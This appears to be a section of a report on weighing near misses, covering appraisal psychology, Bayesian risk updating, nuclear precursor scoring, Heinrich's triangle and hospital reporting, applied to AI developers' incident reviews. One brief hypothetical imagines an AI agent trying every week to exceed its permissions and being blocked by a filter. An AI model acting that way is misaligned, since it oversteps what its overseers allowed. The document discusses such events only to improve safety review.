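How people react to a near miss depends on their own tendencies as well as on the event and its wording. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a questionnaire that measures a person's general tendency to read near misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. Its developers tried 21 questions on 298 people recruited online and kept 10. Scores on the Near-Miss Appraisal scale predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about the same log entry because they differ in this tendency.

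Whether people see a near miss as a warning or as reassurance may also depend on what they already know about the danger, though this is only a hypothesis. Someone who knows roughly how often a certain mistake ends in a near miss and how often in an accident will see a run of near misses as a warning, because more of them mean that an accident is more likely. Someone who doesn't know the ratio has to learn it from experience, and a hundred near misses without an accident suggest to them that none of them was very close. A safety specialist who describes a close call as a warning could therefore reassure colleagues who don't know the ratio.

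The hypothesis, at least in its simplest form, doesn't easily explain why near misses reassured even risk experts, who bought less flood insurance. Perhaps general expertise is no substitute for knowing how often a particular hazard leads to harm. AI developers rarely know this, since nobody has established how often an agent's mistaken command ends in lost data. If the hypothesis is right, developers should be prone to read near misses as signs of resilience, especially with new kinds of system.

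### When escapes become routine

Each near miss in an organisation can lower the standard by which people judge the next, until an exception becomes normal practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the *Challenger* launch.

NASA lost a second shuttle after a similar sequence of events. New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, recounts that foam insulation struck the left wing of *Columbia* during its launch in 2003. Engineers flagged the damage and asked for better images, but managers dismissed the concern, partly because foam had struck shuttles on earlier missions without incident. *Columbia* broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

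The managers had, in effect, interpreted the earlier foam strikes as evidence of resilience. Normalisation goes further than outcome bias because it changes what people regard as abnormal. If an AI agent tries to exceed its permissions every week and a filter blocks it each time, engineers may stop logging the attempts. A later auditor would then find few near misses and might take that as a sign of safety.

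*Columbia* is a persuasive example partly because everyone knows how it ended. After a disaster, investigators look for warnings that people ignored and almost always find some. Nobody makes a comparable list of the oddities engineers accepted that never caused trouble. The two shuttle losses therefore show how badly reassurance can mislead an organisation, but not how often it does.

### Real money and other people

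Most of the experiments asked people to read a short scenario and decide what they would do. Heinrich and colleagues object that such scenarios are hypothetical and leave out the influence of other people. The experiments were not all equally hypothetical, since the materials for Dillon and Tinsley's 2008 experiments describe payoffs to students. But when Heinrich and colleagues ran a test with real money and known odds, they did not find that near misses had the usual reassuring effect.

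The 160 participants traded insurance over 18 rounds. In each round, an animated wheel with 18 fields was spun. If it stopped on the one losing field, anyone without insurance lost 18 units of experimental money, worth €14.40 if that round was chosen for payment. The two fields beside it counted as near-losses. Everyone knew the size and chance of the loss, so a near-loss gave no new information about either.

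Near-losses made no significant difference to how much participants valued the insurance, whether they stated their valuations privately or could see other people's afterwards. When they traded with one another in a market, participants seemed more cautious after a near-loss. Buyers raised their bids by about 0.26 units, compared with an average bid of 2.2 across the whole experiment. Sellers raised their asking prices by about 0.14 units, which was just short of statistical significance.

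Heinrich and colleagues attribute this mainly to uncertainty about what other traders would do. A buyer who isn't alarmed may still bid more if they expect others to react. Similarly, an engineer in a review meeting might argue for a high severity grade because the head of security is likely to want one, though this is speculation. The experiment also has limits. Each participant saw only two near-losses on average, so a small effect on private valuations would be easy to miss. The caution in the market also did not differ significantly from the result when people only saw one another's valuations.

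The position of the wheel may also have mattered. Most of the near-losses resembled those in which the wheel stops just before the penalty, and Wu and colleagues had found that people bet more cautiously after those than after the wheel had passed the penalty. Heinrich and colleagues add that they can't tell whether their participants thought of a near-loss as something that almost happened.

Unlike all these participants, a review team has logs, colleagues and usually more than a few minutes, and it may include the person whose decision is in question. Careful work with the records might correct a false sense of safety, but a wish to close the case might strengthen it. Dillon names group decisions as a logical next subject for research and asks which interpretation would dominate when people with different ones share their experiences, a question close to the central one for post-incident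 reviews.

### How closeness and reassurance fit together

The closeness effect and the reassurance effect can operate in the same person. Closeness makes it easy to picture the deleted database, but whether the picture alarms or comforts depends on how the person interprets the event. An engineer who thinks "we nearly lost everything" is likely to ask for tighter permissions, unless they also think "and we're fine."

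Many near misses never lead people to imagine a worse outcome. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen distinguish harrowing escapes, which are rare and leave people shaken and looking for lessons, from the small failures that occur throughout daily business and do no immediate harm. They argue that people tend to misinterpret or ignore the small failures. A failed command among thousands of others is one of these. Because nobody imagines what else could have happened, how close it came to causing harm doesn't affect their judgment, and they treat the harmless outcome as a success.

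The team members who find a close call most vivid can also differ from those most alarmed by it. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum's darts experiment suggests that people who did not expect a failure will more readily say that it almost happened. If the hypothesis about prior knowledge is right, people who already know the danger will more readily take a close call as a warning. The engineers most startled by a close call might therefore be the quickest to feel safe again, while a colleague who had predicted the failure for months might show little surprise and still want the agent's permissions cut.

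## How much weight a near miss deserves and how to measure the error

To settle their disagreement, the startled engineers and the colleague who had predicted the failure need an estimate of how much harm to expect and a rule for how much one more near miss should change it. They can't settle it by comparing how alarmed they feel. Without such a standard, calling a near miss over-weighted means only that someone else would have reacted less.

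### Two quantities that move in opposite directions

A simple standard multiplies two quantities, much as *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* does:

expected harm events per year = rate of dangerous events × chance that one gets through to harm

A dangerous event is one that could well have ended in harm, whether or not it did. The agent's command to delete a database is therefore a dangerous event in all three versions of the story.

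A near miss is evidence about both how often dangerous events happen and how likely they are to cause harm. It should raise the estimate of the rate, because another dangerous event has happened, and usually lower the estimate of the chance of harm, because that event ended without any. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a committee report that compares practice across several industries, calls near misses inherently ambiguous for this reason. Someone who treats a near miss only as a warning or only as reassurance may be overlooking half of the evidence.

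To combine the halves, a company needs a starting estimate of each quantity, called a prior. For the rate of events, the usual choice is a Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a steady average pace. The company doesn't know that pace, so it uses a curve called a gamma distribution to describe how likely each possible value is. The curve is set by two numbers, the "shape", which works like the number of events the company has already seen, and the "rate", which is different from the rate of events and works like the number of years it took to see them. The company adds new events to the shape and new years to the rate, then divides the shape by the rate to get its revised estimate of the pace.

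A binomial model assumes that every dangerous event has the same chance of causing harm, independent of the others. The company expresses its belief about that chance as a beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of earlier events that did and did not cause harm. Each new event adds one to the matching count, and the estimated chance of harm is the harmful count divided by the total.

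The priors are independent, meaning that the company doesn't think learning the rate would tell it anything about the chance, so it can update them separately and multiply the two averages. This assumption is questionable because a new model that issues more dangerous commands might also be better at getting them past a check, in which case multiplying the averages would understate the harm.

Safety engineers already use these tools. *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (2022) treats counts of unsafe acts as binomial and counts of incidents as Poisson, with beta and gamma priors. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), which concerns faults on electricity grids, explains what goes wrong without a prior. If a generator has never tripped in four years of records, dividing trips by years gives a rate of zero, and the generator drops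 out of the risk calculation however large it is. With a gamma prior, it keeps a small positive rate. Without a prior, an AI developer whose near misses had never led to harm would likewise estimate its chance of harm as zero.

### Forty escapes in a year

Suppose a developer's agents issue 40 dangerous commands in one year and none does harm. Before that year, the company's prior for the chance that such a command does harm was Beta(1,19), as if it had already seen 20 such commands and one had done harm, so its estimate was 5 per cent. After the 40 harmless commands, the distribution becomes Beta(1,59) and the estimate falls to 1 in 60, or 1.7 per cent. The company can also be more confident that the chance is low, since its probability that the true figure exceeds 5 per cent falls from about 38 per cent to about 5 per cent.

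Expected harm may have risen or fallen, depending on how many dangerous commands the company had expected. If it had expected about 2 a year, with a gamma prior of shape 2 and rate 1, its new estimate of the annual rate is (2 + 40) / (1 + 1), or 21. If it had expected 40, with shape 40 and rate 1, the estimate is (40 + 40) / (1 + 1), which is still 40.

| | Company that expected 2 events | Company that expected 40 events |
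|---|---|---|
| Estimated events a year, before | 2 | 40 |
| Estimated events a year, after | 21 | 40 |
| Chance of harm per event, before | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of harm per event, after | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Expected harm events a year, before | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| Expected harm events a year, after | 0.35 | 0.67 |

After the same 40 escapes, one company should be more worried and the other less. With these priors, expected harm stays at 0.40 a year for a company that expected 8 events. It rises for a company that expected fewer and falls for one that expected more.

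The reassured company still faces nearly twice as much expected harm as the alarmed one. Likewise, the engineer who had predicted the failure can reasonably be a little less worried after a year of near misses and still be more worried than anyone else. A reviewer who measured weight only by how much people changed their minds would miss this.

The calculation also supports the hypothesis that people who already know how often a mistake leads to harm will see near misses as warnings. If the company that expected 2 events had known for certain that the chance of harm was 5 per cent, it could have learned only about the rate of events from the 40 escapes. Its expected harm would have risen from 0.10 to 1.05 a year, three times the figure it reaches when it is also learning the chance of harm.

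A different prior for the chance that an event causes harm can reverse the answer. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a deliberately cautious prior, Beta(1,1), which puts the average probability of failure at one half. Forty harmless events reduce that to 1 in 42. With this prior, the same log would lower expected harm from 1.0 to 0.5 a year for the company that expected 2 events, instead of raising it.

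The foam strikes on the space shuttle show that a long run of escapes can offer little reassurance when the possible harm is severe. Investigators found strikes on 65 of the 79 missions for which there were photographs, according to the National Academy of Engineering. If we start from a Beta(1,1) prior and treat each of the 65 as a fair trial that ended safely, the estimated chance that the next strike would be catastrophic is 1 in 67, or 1.5 per cent. That is very high for something that happened on most flights and could kill the crew. Strikes differ in size and location, so the figure is only illustrative, but it does not support the belief that foam was harmless. The risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck had concluded by 1993 that burn-through after a foam strike was likely enough to deserve attention.

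The assumption of a steady rate is probably the weakest part of the standard for AI developers. Suppose the company had seen 20 dangerous commands over ten years and then 40 in the eleventh. The formula would average them and put the rate at 5.5 a year, and expected harm would fall slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. These estimates aren't credible, because a jump from 2 a year to 40 means that something has changed, most likely the model or its permissions, and the old record no longer applies. A company that replaces its models every few months should therefore give its prior for the rate little weight.

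Because so much depends on the priors, a company should write them down before the year starts. Otherwise a reviewer can justify almost any reaction afterwards by choosing priors that fit it. Reviewers can then check a reaction against the recorded priors. A company that expected 2 events, saw 40 and loosened its agents' permissions because nothing bad had happened would be under-weighting its near misses. If it expected 40, saw 40 and treated them as proof that the danger had grown, it would be over-weighting them. This test applies to calculated risk, not the felt risk that near misses seem to lower. The formula also treats all harm events as equal, so a company whose events differ greatly in severity would have to multiply by the likely damage.

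### Escapes that owe nothing to the safeguard

The calculation so far treats all 40 escapes alike. Suppose the scheduled check held 39 of the commands, while the other got past it and failed only because the server was down. Counting all 40 as successes for the check gives the 1.7 per cent chance of failure in the table. Counting 39 successes and one failure, with the same prior, gives Beta(2,58), which has a mean of 3.3 per cent.

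If the company's servers are down 1 per cent of the time, 99 in 100 future failures of the check will end in a deletion. The company that expected 2 dangerous events should then expect about 0.69 harm events a year, almost double the 0.35 it gets by crediting the check for the lucky escape. If the server had been running and the company had lost the database, the estimate would have been only slightly higher, at 0.70. Misreading one log entry in 40 can therefore halve the estimate of risk.

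Some luck recurs often enough to protect people, and a company can count it, but as a third quantity estimated from its own evidence. For example, server records are a much better guide to how often servers are down than one near miss is. The company also needs to know what luck it has been relying on, because that luck can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. An engineer who made the servers more reliable would make the agent more dangerous, perhaps without realising it.

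Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes how the pilots of Southwest Flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000. The aircraft went through a fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. That kind of approach had worked before, and investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. Safe landings on long runways are therefore weak evidence that the approach is safe.

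### How nuclear regulators score a close call

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a formal method for weighing a near miss by how likely it was to end in damage to the reactor core, even though no damage occurred. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. After a sudden event, such as the loss of outside electricity, staff calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that event and any accompanying equipment failures. When equipment has been broken for some time without an emergency, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period.

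An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, though the threshold for sudden events can be higher at some plants. A score of 1 in 10,000 makes it an important precursor, and 1 in 1,000 a significant one. In terms of the formula above, the conditional probability estimates the chance that a dangerous event leads to harm. It comes mainly from a model of the plant, not from how the event ended.

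The scores often don't match how frightening an event sounds. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana that shut down the reactor and took 41 minutes to put out. It scored 6 in a million. At the Catawba plant, a faulty controller for a fan in an emergency generator's room went uncorrected for 274 days and was graded at between 1 and 10 in a million. People would surely talk more about the fire, but the two events were of roughly similar importance. Only the fan problem counted as a precursor, because the fire scored below Waterford's threshold for sudden events, which is 18 in a million.

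The case closest to a classic near miss occurred at Watts Bar in Tennessee. One of two systems for removing heat from the reactor was out of service for maintenance when an operator closed a valve by mistake and disabled the other. The plant lost the whole safety function for four minutes, until the operator reopened the valve, yet the NRC put the event in its lowest band. This seems right if an emergency was very unlikely to begin in those four minutes. The same mistake left uncorrected for a month would have deserved a much higher score, even if it had looked no more dramatic.

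The number of precursors is a poor measure of total risk. NRC staff identified 74 between 2015 and 2024, and just two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. If the risk from AI developers' near misses is similarly uneven, a company could halve the number in its log without becoming much safer, or could put too much effort into most of them and too little into the few that account for most of the risk.

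AI developers can't simply copy the method. The NRC has standardised risk models of each plant, built on decades of data about pumps, valves and generators, but nobody has a comparable model of the ways an agent can misread an instruction. Even the nuclear models can be wrong, for instance by treating two failures as independent when one makes the other more likely. The National Academy of Engineering points out that precursors can expose this error, because linked failures occur together more often than the model predicts.

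A developer could still ask the NRC's question and answer it in rough bands such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. These would stop a reviewer from giving an event the lowest grade only because it ended well. Unlike a nuclear operator, the developer can also rerun the model in the same situation and count how often harm follows.

### The accident triangle

A much older approach assumes that near misses and accidents occur in a fixed ratio. In the 1930s the American safety specialist Herbert Heinrich proposed that for each major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich's followers added that small and large accidents have similar causes, so preventing the small ones should also prevent the large ones.

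If the ratio were fixed, near misses would be easy to weigh. We would already know the chance that an event causes harm and would only have to learn how often events occur. Every near miss would then be a warning, and the 40 harmless events could never be reassuring.

Critics dispute both the ratio and the idea of shared causes. The safety writer Fred Manuele, cited in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, noted that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why. Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. Manuele also argued that deaths and severe injuries often come without any warning from lesser incidents. Studies of causes have given mixed results, and one in health care found no fixed ratio.

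Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested part of the theory on more than 25,000 American mines over 13 years. They found that incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next, and that more severe incidents were stronger predictors, as the triangle implies. But the triangle's shape depended on how they divided incidents by severity. *Heinrich Revisited*, another analysis of mine data, also found that lesser incidents can predict deaths the following year, though with significant caveats.

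These results support a weaker claim than Heinrich's. Near misses at a workplace carry some information about later deaths, which is a good reason not to dismiss them. But a mine with many small accidents may be dangerous in general, so the correlation doesn't show that preventing small accidents would prevent deaths. It also doesn't give a ratio that other industries could use. The mines' reportable incidents without injury include roof falls and unplanned explosions, which have little in common with an agent's failed commands.

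People still cite Heinrich's ratio, and not always accurately. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* (Yamamoto, Nagata and colleagues, 2024) states that there are 300 near misses behind each minor accident. With 29 minor accidents to each major one, that would make 8,700 near misses per major accident instead of Heinrich's 300. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, an online forum post, applies a ratio of about 100 to 1 from other fields to nuclear war and concludes that the probability of war has been very high. That may be true, but a ratio from other fields can't establish it. An AI developer that borrowed a ratio from factories would make the same mistake, and would be setting the weight of its near misses before examining any of them.

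### The first near miss and the tenth

A near miss of a new kind usually deserves more weight than one that repeats a familiar pattern. In the earlier example of the company that expected 2 dangerous events, a year without any would lower its expected harm to 0.05 a year. A single near miss would make that figure 0.071, or 43 per cent higher. A tenth near miss would raise it only from 0.190 to 0.200, or about 5 per cent.

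The formula probably understates the value of the first near miss of a given kind, because it assumes the company already knew such an event was possible and had a prior for it. The National Academy of Engineering notes that a precursor can reveal a way of failing that nobody had thought of, which engineers can then add to their model of the system. Before an agent first tried to delete a database, the company may not have included such events in its risk estimates at all.

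A company that spends a week on the first near miss of a given kind and an hour on the tenth isn't necessarily over-weighting the first. Later ones can still matter. If engineers fixed the problem after the third, the next occurrence is the first evidence that the fix didn't work. If the company fixed nothing, the tenth needs no further investigation, but it strengthens the case for fixing the problem.

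Definitions can also easily exclude novel events. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes an automated system at American air traffic control centres that applied precise definitions of a safety violation and tended to find well-known problems. Controllers did not report one near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York because it didn't meet the technical definition of an error. A severity form that lists only the failures a developer has already seen could leave out the most informative events in the same way.

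### More near misses without more danger

A rising count of near misses can mean that a system has become more dangerous or that people have become better at noticing danger. *Flirting with Disaster* (Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2005) gives the example of a voluntary scheme through which American pilots and controllers report safety problems. Reports rose tenfold between 1983 and 1991 while accident rates stayed roughly constant. Tamuz likewise warns that changes in the number of voluntary reports do not reliably indicate changes in safety. Automatic detection gives more dependable counts. Railways, for example, record every train that passes a red signal, so an increase there suggests growing danger.

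An AI developer's automatic counts are dependable only while its monitoring stays the same. Suppose its agents issue 40 dangerous commands every year, and it replaces a monitor that caught 8 of them with one that catches 32. The company that expected 2 events would calculate an expected harm of 0.18 a year from the old monitor's count and 0.33 from the new one's, even though the agents are no more dangerous than before. To correct for this, the company needs to know what share of events each monitor catches, which it could estimate by planting harmless test commands and counting how many each monitor flags.

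Near-miss counts also need to be compared with the amount of activity that produced them. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance data from four airports, in which aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times and never collided. Atlanta had the most of these events, 21, and Memphis had 5. But Atlanta had about 253,000 interactions between aircraft and Memphis had about 16,000, so the rate per 10,000 interactions was 0.8 in Atlanta and 3.0 in Memphis.

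The researchers ask whether Atlanta's close encounters, even when divided by the right denominator, show a greater risk of collision or more skill at handling aircraft close together. Those are the two quantities in the formula, and we can't distinguish them from a month without collisions. An AI company whose agents do ten times as much work as last year faces the same question, and should at least divide its near misses by the number of tasks.

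### Matched events that differ only in closeness

The standard allows direct tests of developers for the two errors. The two tests described here are proposals, and no AI developer appears to have published results from either.

In the simpler method, the people who normally assign severity grades grade written descriptions of events. The versions of each description have the same cause, state of the safeguards and potential harm, and differ only in how close the event came to causing harm.

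Keeping them the same is hard because closeness is sometimes real evidence of a thin margin. Suppose a filter blocks any command that it scores above 0.50 for danger. A command that scored 0.51 came closer to getting through than one that scored 0.99. Reviewers should take it more seriously, because a similar command might score 0.49 and get through. An experiment that used these two versions would count good judgement as an error.

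The versions should instead vary a kind of closeness that doesn't help predict future incidents. In all three, the agent misreads the same instruction and the check fails in the same way. In the first two, the command then fails because of an unrelated server outage, and the server comes back two minutes later in one and nine hours later in the other. Reviewers read that the agent doesn't retry and that such outages vary randomly in length. In the third, the server is running and the database is deleted. Reviewers grade how urgently the company should act to prevent a recurrence, leaving out any work needed to restore data or compensate the customer.

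By the standard, all three deserve practically the same grade. The results would then have these meanings:

- If reviewers grade the two-minute escape above the nine-hour one, the closeness effect is influencing their grades. This alone doesn't show whether the closer escape is graded too high or the more distant one too low.
- If they also grade the two-minute escape above the deletion, they are over-weighting vivid near misses compared with harm events.
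- If they grade both escapes below the deletion, they are under-weighting near misses. They could do this and still put the two-minute escape above the nine-hour one, so both biases can appear together.
- If all three grades are about equal, neither bias is visible.

Because these comparisons are relative, reviewers who gave everything the top grade would pass. The company should therefore also calculate the correct grade from its written priors before the test begins.

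In a similar hospital study, Kundu, Jung and colleagues (2019) showed staff in a radiation oncology department six versions of an event involving a pacemaker, which doctors must check before radiation treatment. In some versions a check prevented the harm, in others chance did, and in one the patient developed an irregular heartbeat. The researchers asked staff how likely they were to report each event and how successful they considered it. The versions differed in the safeguard as well as in how close the event came to harm, which suits a study of reporting but would not isolate the effect of closeness.

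Each reviewer should see only one version of a given event, because comparing versions side by side tends to exaggerate the effect. This design requires many reviewers. If each graded a single event, a developer would need about 64 reviewers per version for a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 400 for a fifth of a standard deviation. Few companies have that many incident reviewers. Asking each reviewer to grade a dozen unrelated events would help, as would pooling results across companies. Reviewers may also differ so much in how they use the scale that a small effect goes undetected. *Interrater reliability of a near-miss risk index for incident learning systems* (Mullen, Nyflot and colleagues, 2016) examined this kind of disagreement in radiation oncology. A developer should measure the disagreement among its own reviewers before drawing any conclusion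 from a null result.

### Regrading the log with outcomes hidden

The other proposed test uses the company's existing log, because written scenarios can't show how reviewers behave when the event is real and their own system is at fault. Someone draws a random sample of near misses and harm events, including entries that received the lowest grade and that nobody looked at again. An editor removes the ending of each, and reviewers who don't know the events regrade them. The company then compares the new grades with the originals.

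The editor should hide whether harm followed but keep everything known about the safeguards up to that point. In the database case, reviewers would learn that the check had missed the command, but not whether the server was up. The editor can't hide the outcome when the check held the command, because saying that the check worked reveals that no harm followed. Such events should form a separate group, and the main comparison should use events in which chance decided the outcome.

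Blind reviewers may be stricter or more lenient than the original ones across the board, so a difference between original and blind grades in one group means little until it is compared with the difference in the other. Suppose grades run from 1 to 5, and the original reviewers graded near misses 0.8 lower than the blind reviewers did and harm events 0.5 higher. That would be strong evidence that knowing the outcome lowers the weight of near misses relative to harm events. If the original reviewers had graded near misses higher than the blind reviewers did, but not harm events, the company would be over-weighting near misses. An equal shift in both groups would show only that one set of reviewers was stricter overall.

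The form could produce the pattern. If the company defines severity as damage done, an engineer who gives a harmless escape the lowest grade is following the rules, not showing outcome bias. The company might still be under-weighting near misses, but the remedy would be to add a separate grade for future risk to the form rather than to train reviewers.

An edited account can also hint at the outcome. Someone who knew the database was safe may have written two lines, and someone who knew it was lost two pages. Rebuilding each account from timestamps and system records would be safer. Well-known incidents would have to be left out because reviewers would recognise them, and this would remove some of the most serious cases. The sample can also include only events that somebody logged.

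## Which close calls staff report and what reviews learn from them

In experiments on closeness and outcome bias, researchers present people with an event and ask for their reaction. In an organisation, somebody first has to notice the event, see it as a near miss and decide to report it. An AI developer's monitoring software may record some near misses automatically, but a failed command gets its own entry in the incident log only if an engineer thinks it deserves one. Much of the evidence on how people decide what to report comes from hospitals.

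### Staff report closer calls more readily

How close an event came to causing harm seems to affect reporting. In *Psychological safety and near miss events in radiation oncology*, Kundu, Jung and colleagues gave 95 hospital staff six versions of the case about checking for a pacemaker before radiation treatment. Staff rated from 1 to 7 how likely others would be to report each version and how much they themselves considered it a success.

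| What happened | Likelihood of a report | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Staff checked, and the patient had no pacemaker | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| The routine check prevented harm | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| Nobody checked, but the patient happened to have no pacemaker | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Somebody happened to check, which prevented harm | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| A patient with a pacemaker had the treatment and came to no harm | 6.1 | 1.6 |
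| A patient with a pacemaker had the treatment and developed an irregular heartbeat | 6.5 | 1.2 |

When the department missed the check and no harm followed, staff thought a report was much more likely if the patient turned out to have a pacemaker than if not (6.1 against 4.6), though both cases are about equally good evidence that the department sometimes misses the check. The closeness effect predicts this pattern, but it may not explain the whole gap. A patient who has had radiation with a pacemaker may need monitoring, which is a good reason to file a report. Staff also ranked all six versions against one another, which tends to exaggerate differences.

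Actual harm made a report even more likely, but only by 0.4 points. The same people seem to have responded to both closeness and outcome, ranking harm above a narrow escape and a narrow escape above a distant one. These ratings give no evidence that near misses get more attention than harm events.

The success ratings seem to conflict with Dillon and Tinsley's finding that people judge a lucky manager much as they judge a successful one. The hospital staff rated lucky escapes almost as badly as the case that ended in harm. They rated only the escape in which the routine check prevented harm as a success. They may have known the procedure well enough to see that it had failed, or comparing the versions may have made the failure obvious. Rating an event rather than a colleague may also have made it easier to be severe.

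A related survey of 78 radiation oncology staff found that they were more willing to report a near miss when they regarded it as a failure. *Missing the near miss* (Kundu, Jung and Valle, 2021) likewise concluded that biases in how people perceive a near miss can affect their willingness to report it.

### Who feels safe enough to report

The survey of 78 staff was mainly about psychological safety, a shared belief that people can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior, without suffering for it. Staff answered questions about this and then said how willing they would be to report five events. The events ranged from standard care with no harm, through three near misses, to a "hit" in which the patient came to harm. In the near misses, harm "could have happened", a "fortuitous catch" prevented it, or it "almost happened".

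People who felt psychologically safer were more willing to report the hit (odds ratio 1.96), the event that almost happened (1.60) and the fortuitous catch (1.60). Psychological safety had no statistically significant relationship with willingness to report standard care or the event that could have happened.

An odds ratio of 1.60 means that each step up in psychological safety multiplies the odds of a higher willingness rating by 1.60. If someone had an even chance of giving at least a 6 out of 7, one step up would raise that chance to about 62 per cent, or to about 66 per cent for the hit. These ratios don't measure reporting rates, so an event with a high ratio could still go mostly unreported, and an event could have a low ratio because nearly everyone reports it, however frightened they are.

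The researchers concluded that psychological safety matters more as an event gets closer to harm, which goes slightly beyond their results. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were 1.19 to 3.23 for the hit and 1.07 to 2.37 for the event that almost happened, so the two associations could easily be the same. In Kundu and colleagues' pacemaker results, the association was slightly stronger for the chance check (0.53) than for the case that ended in harm (0.43). Both sets of results do support the idea that fear can keep serious close calls out of a log. People may see a narrow escape as more worth reporting and, because somebody could be blamed for it, as more dangerous to report.

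Saying in a survey that you would file a report is also different from filing one. In *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems*, Jung and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from a radiation oncology department to the reports its staff had filed in 2018, and found nearly the reverse pattern across professions. Senior doctors felt safest, averaging 5.68 out of 7, and doctors filed the fewest reports. Radiation therapists felt least safe, at 3.56, but averaged 1.35 reports each. Physicists and dosimetrists, who also scored low, averaged 1.78.

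Interviews with 24 staff suggested why. The reporting system was an online form, so people who would not challenge a doctor face to face could write down what they had seen. One therapist said that even with a name attached, typing a report "feels safer" than explaining an event to a committee. Senior doctors had less use for the form because they could tell the chief therapist what had gone wrong. That conversation might fix the problem quickly, but it leaves no record for others to learn from.

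The comparison doesn't show that fear makes people report more. A physicist may come across more errors than a doctor, and within each profession the people who feel safer might still report more. Jung and colleagues also had to leave out 74 anonymous reports, more than a third of the year's total, and frightened staff may have written many of them. The relationship looks inconsistent elsewhere too. In the systematic review *Psychological safety and patient safety*, only five of nine studies found a significant link between the two, and all five findings needed qualification.

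An AI developer could have the same gap in reports from its senior staff. If a senior engineer notices that an agent nearly deleted a database, messages a colleague and gets the permissions changed within the hour, the company has responded well, but its log has no entry for the event. An outsider who read only the log would conclude that the company had ignored the event or that it had never happened.

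### Fixing the problem and forgetting it

Most close calls in a hospital are small, and the person who notices one can usually fix it. Hewitt and Chreim (2015), in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, interviewed 40 people at a Canadian teaching hospital about what they did after noticing a close call. They nearly always fixed the problem without reporting it. One nurse picked up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid, noticed and put it back. The nurse had been told that this was a near miss and needed a report, but objected that "we would drown in paperwork if we did that".

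The nurse has a point, because a single wrong bag is weak evidence about next month's risk and reporting it takes time from patients. Not reporting one such event may give it the right weight. But the rate of such events is informative, and nobody can work out the rate if everyone forgets the events. One of the hospital's educators described nurses who opened five or six dry alcohol swabs to find a wet one and carried on working. The hospital learned of the faulty supply only when somebody asked why all the swabs were dry.

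Staff often didn't report an event because it had caused no harm. In one case, staff injected a patient with fast-acting insulin instead of the slow-acting kind, but noticed early and prevented serious harm. The resident involved thought there was no need for a report because everything had turned out fine. This is outcome bias, occurring before any reviewer sees the event. A nurse, however, thought that a prescription for a hundred times the proper dose would deserve a report even after someone had corrected it, because of the harm it could have done.

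Many staff also don't know what a near miss is. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, asked nurses at a Chinese hospital to pick the right definition from four. Only 33 per cent did, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while 42 per cent chose the definition of a hazard. Asked how often staff reported mistakes that were caught before affecting a patient, 50.7 per cent answered rarely or never, and 4 per cent answered always.

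The hospital's own records suggest that even these answers were too optimistic. It employed 1,132 nurses, and its reporting system held 22 near misses for all of 2020, yet the nurses' average score for intention to report was 4.13 out of 5. People evidently intend to report much more than they do, which is a reason to be careful with the pacemaker ratings and every other survey of willingness. The nurses sometimes warned one another about close calls on WeChat, a messaging app. Feng and colleagues note that these messages may keep colleagues alert but are hard to find later, a problem shared by companies that rely on chat channels.

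*Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey, covering 2,200 operating-room nurses at another Chinese hospital. Of the 1,551 who had seen a near miss in the past year, only 478, or 30.8 per cent, had formally reported any. The share of near misses reported could differ, because a nurse who saw eight and reported one counts as a reporter. Li and colleagues did not estimate that share, since nurses gave ranges instead of exact numbers. But the nurses reported at most 37 per cent of the near misses they saw, based on the fewest they could have seen (4,588) and the most they could have reported (1,693).

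About 65 per cent of the nurses agreed that reporting prevents future harm, but only 36 per cent found the process easy and only 23 per cent said they received feedback. Fear of blame deterred 63 per cent and lack of time 57 per cent. After Li and colleagues adjusted for other factors, nurses who thought better of the reporting system were more likely to have used it, with an odds ratio of 2.19 for each standard deviation. A general climate of speaking up made no detectable difference. This is consistent with the radiation department's experience with its online form, although the survey can't establish causation. Nurses who have filed a report and heard back will naturally think better of the system, and a good climate might work by reducing the fear of blame, which the analysis counted separately.

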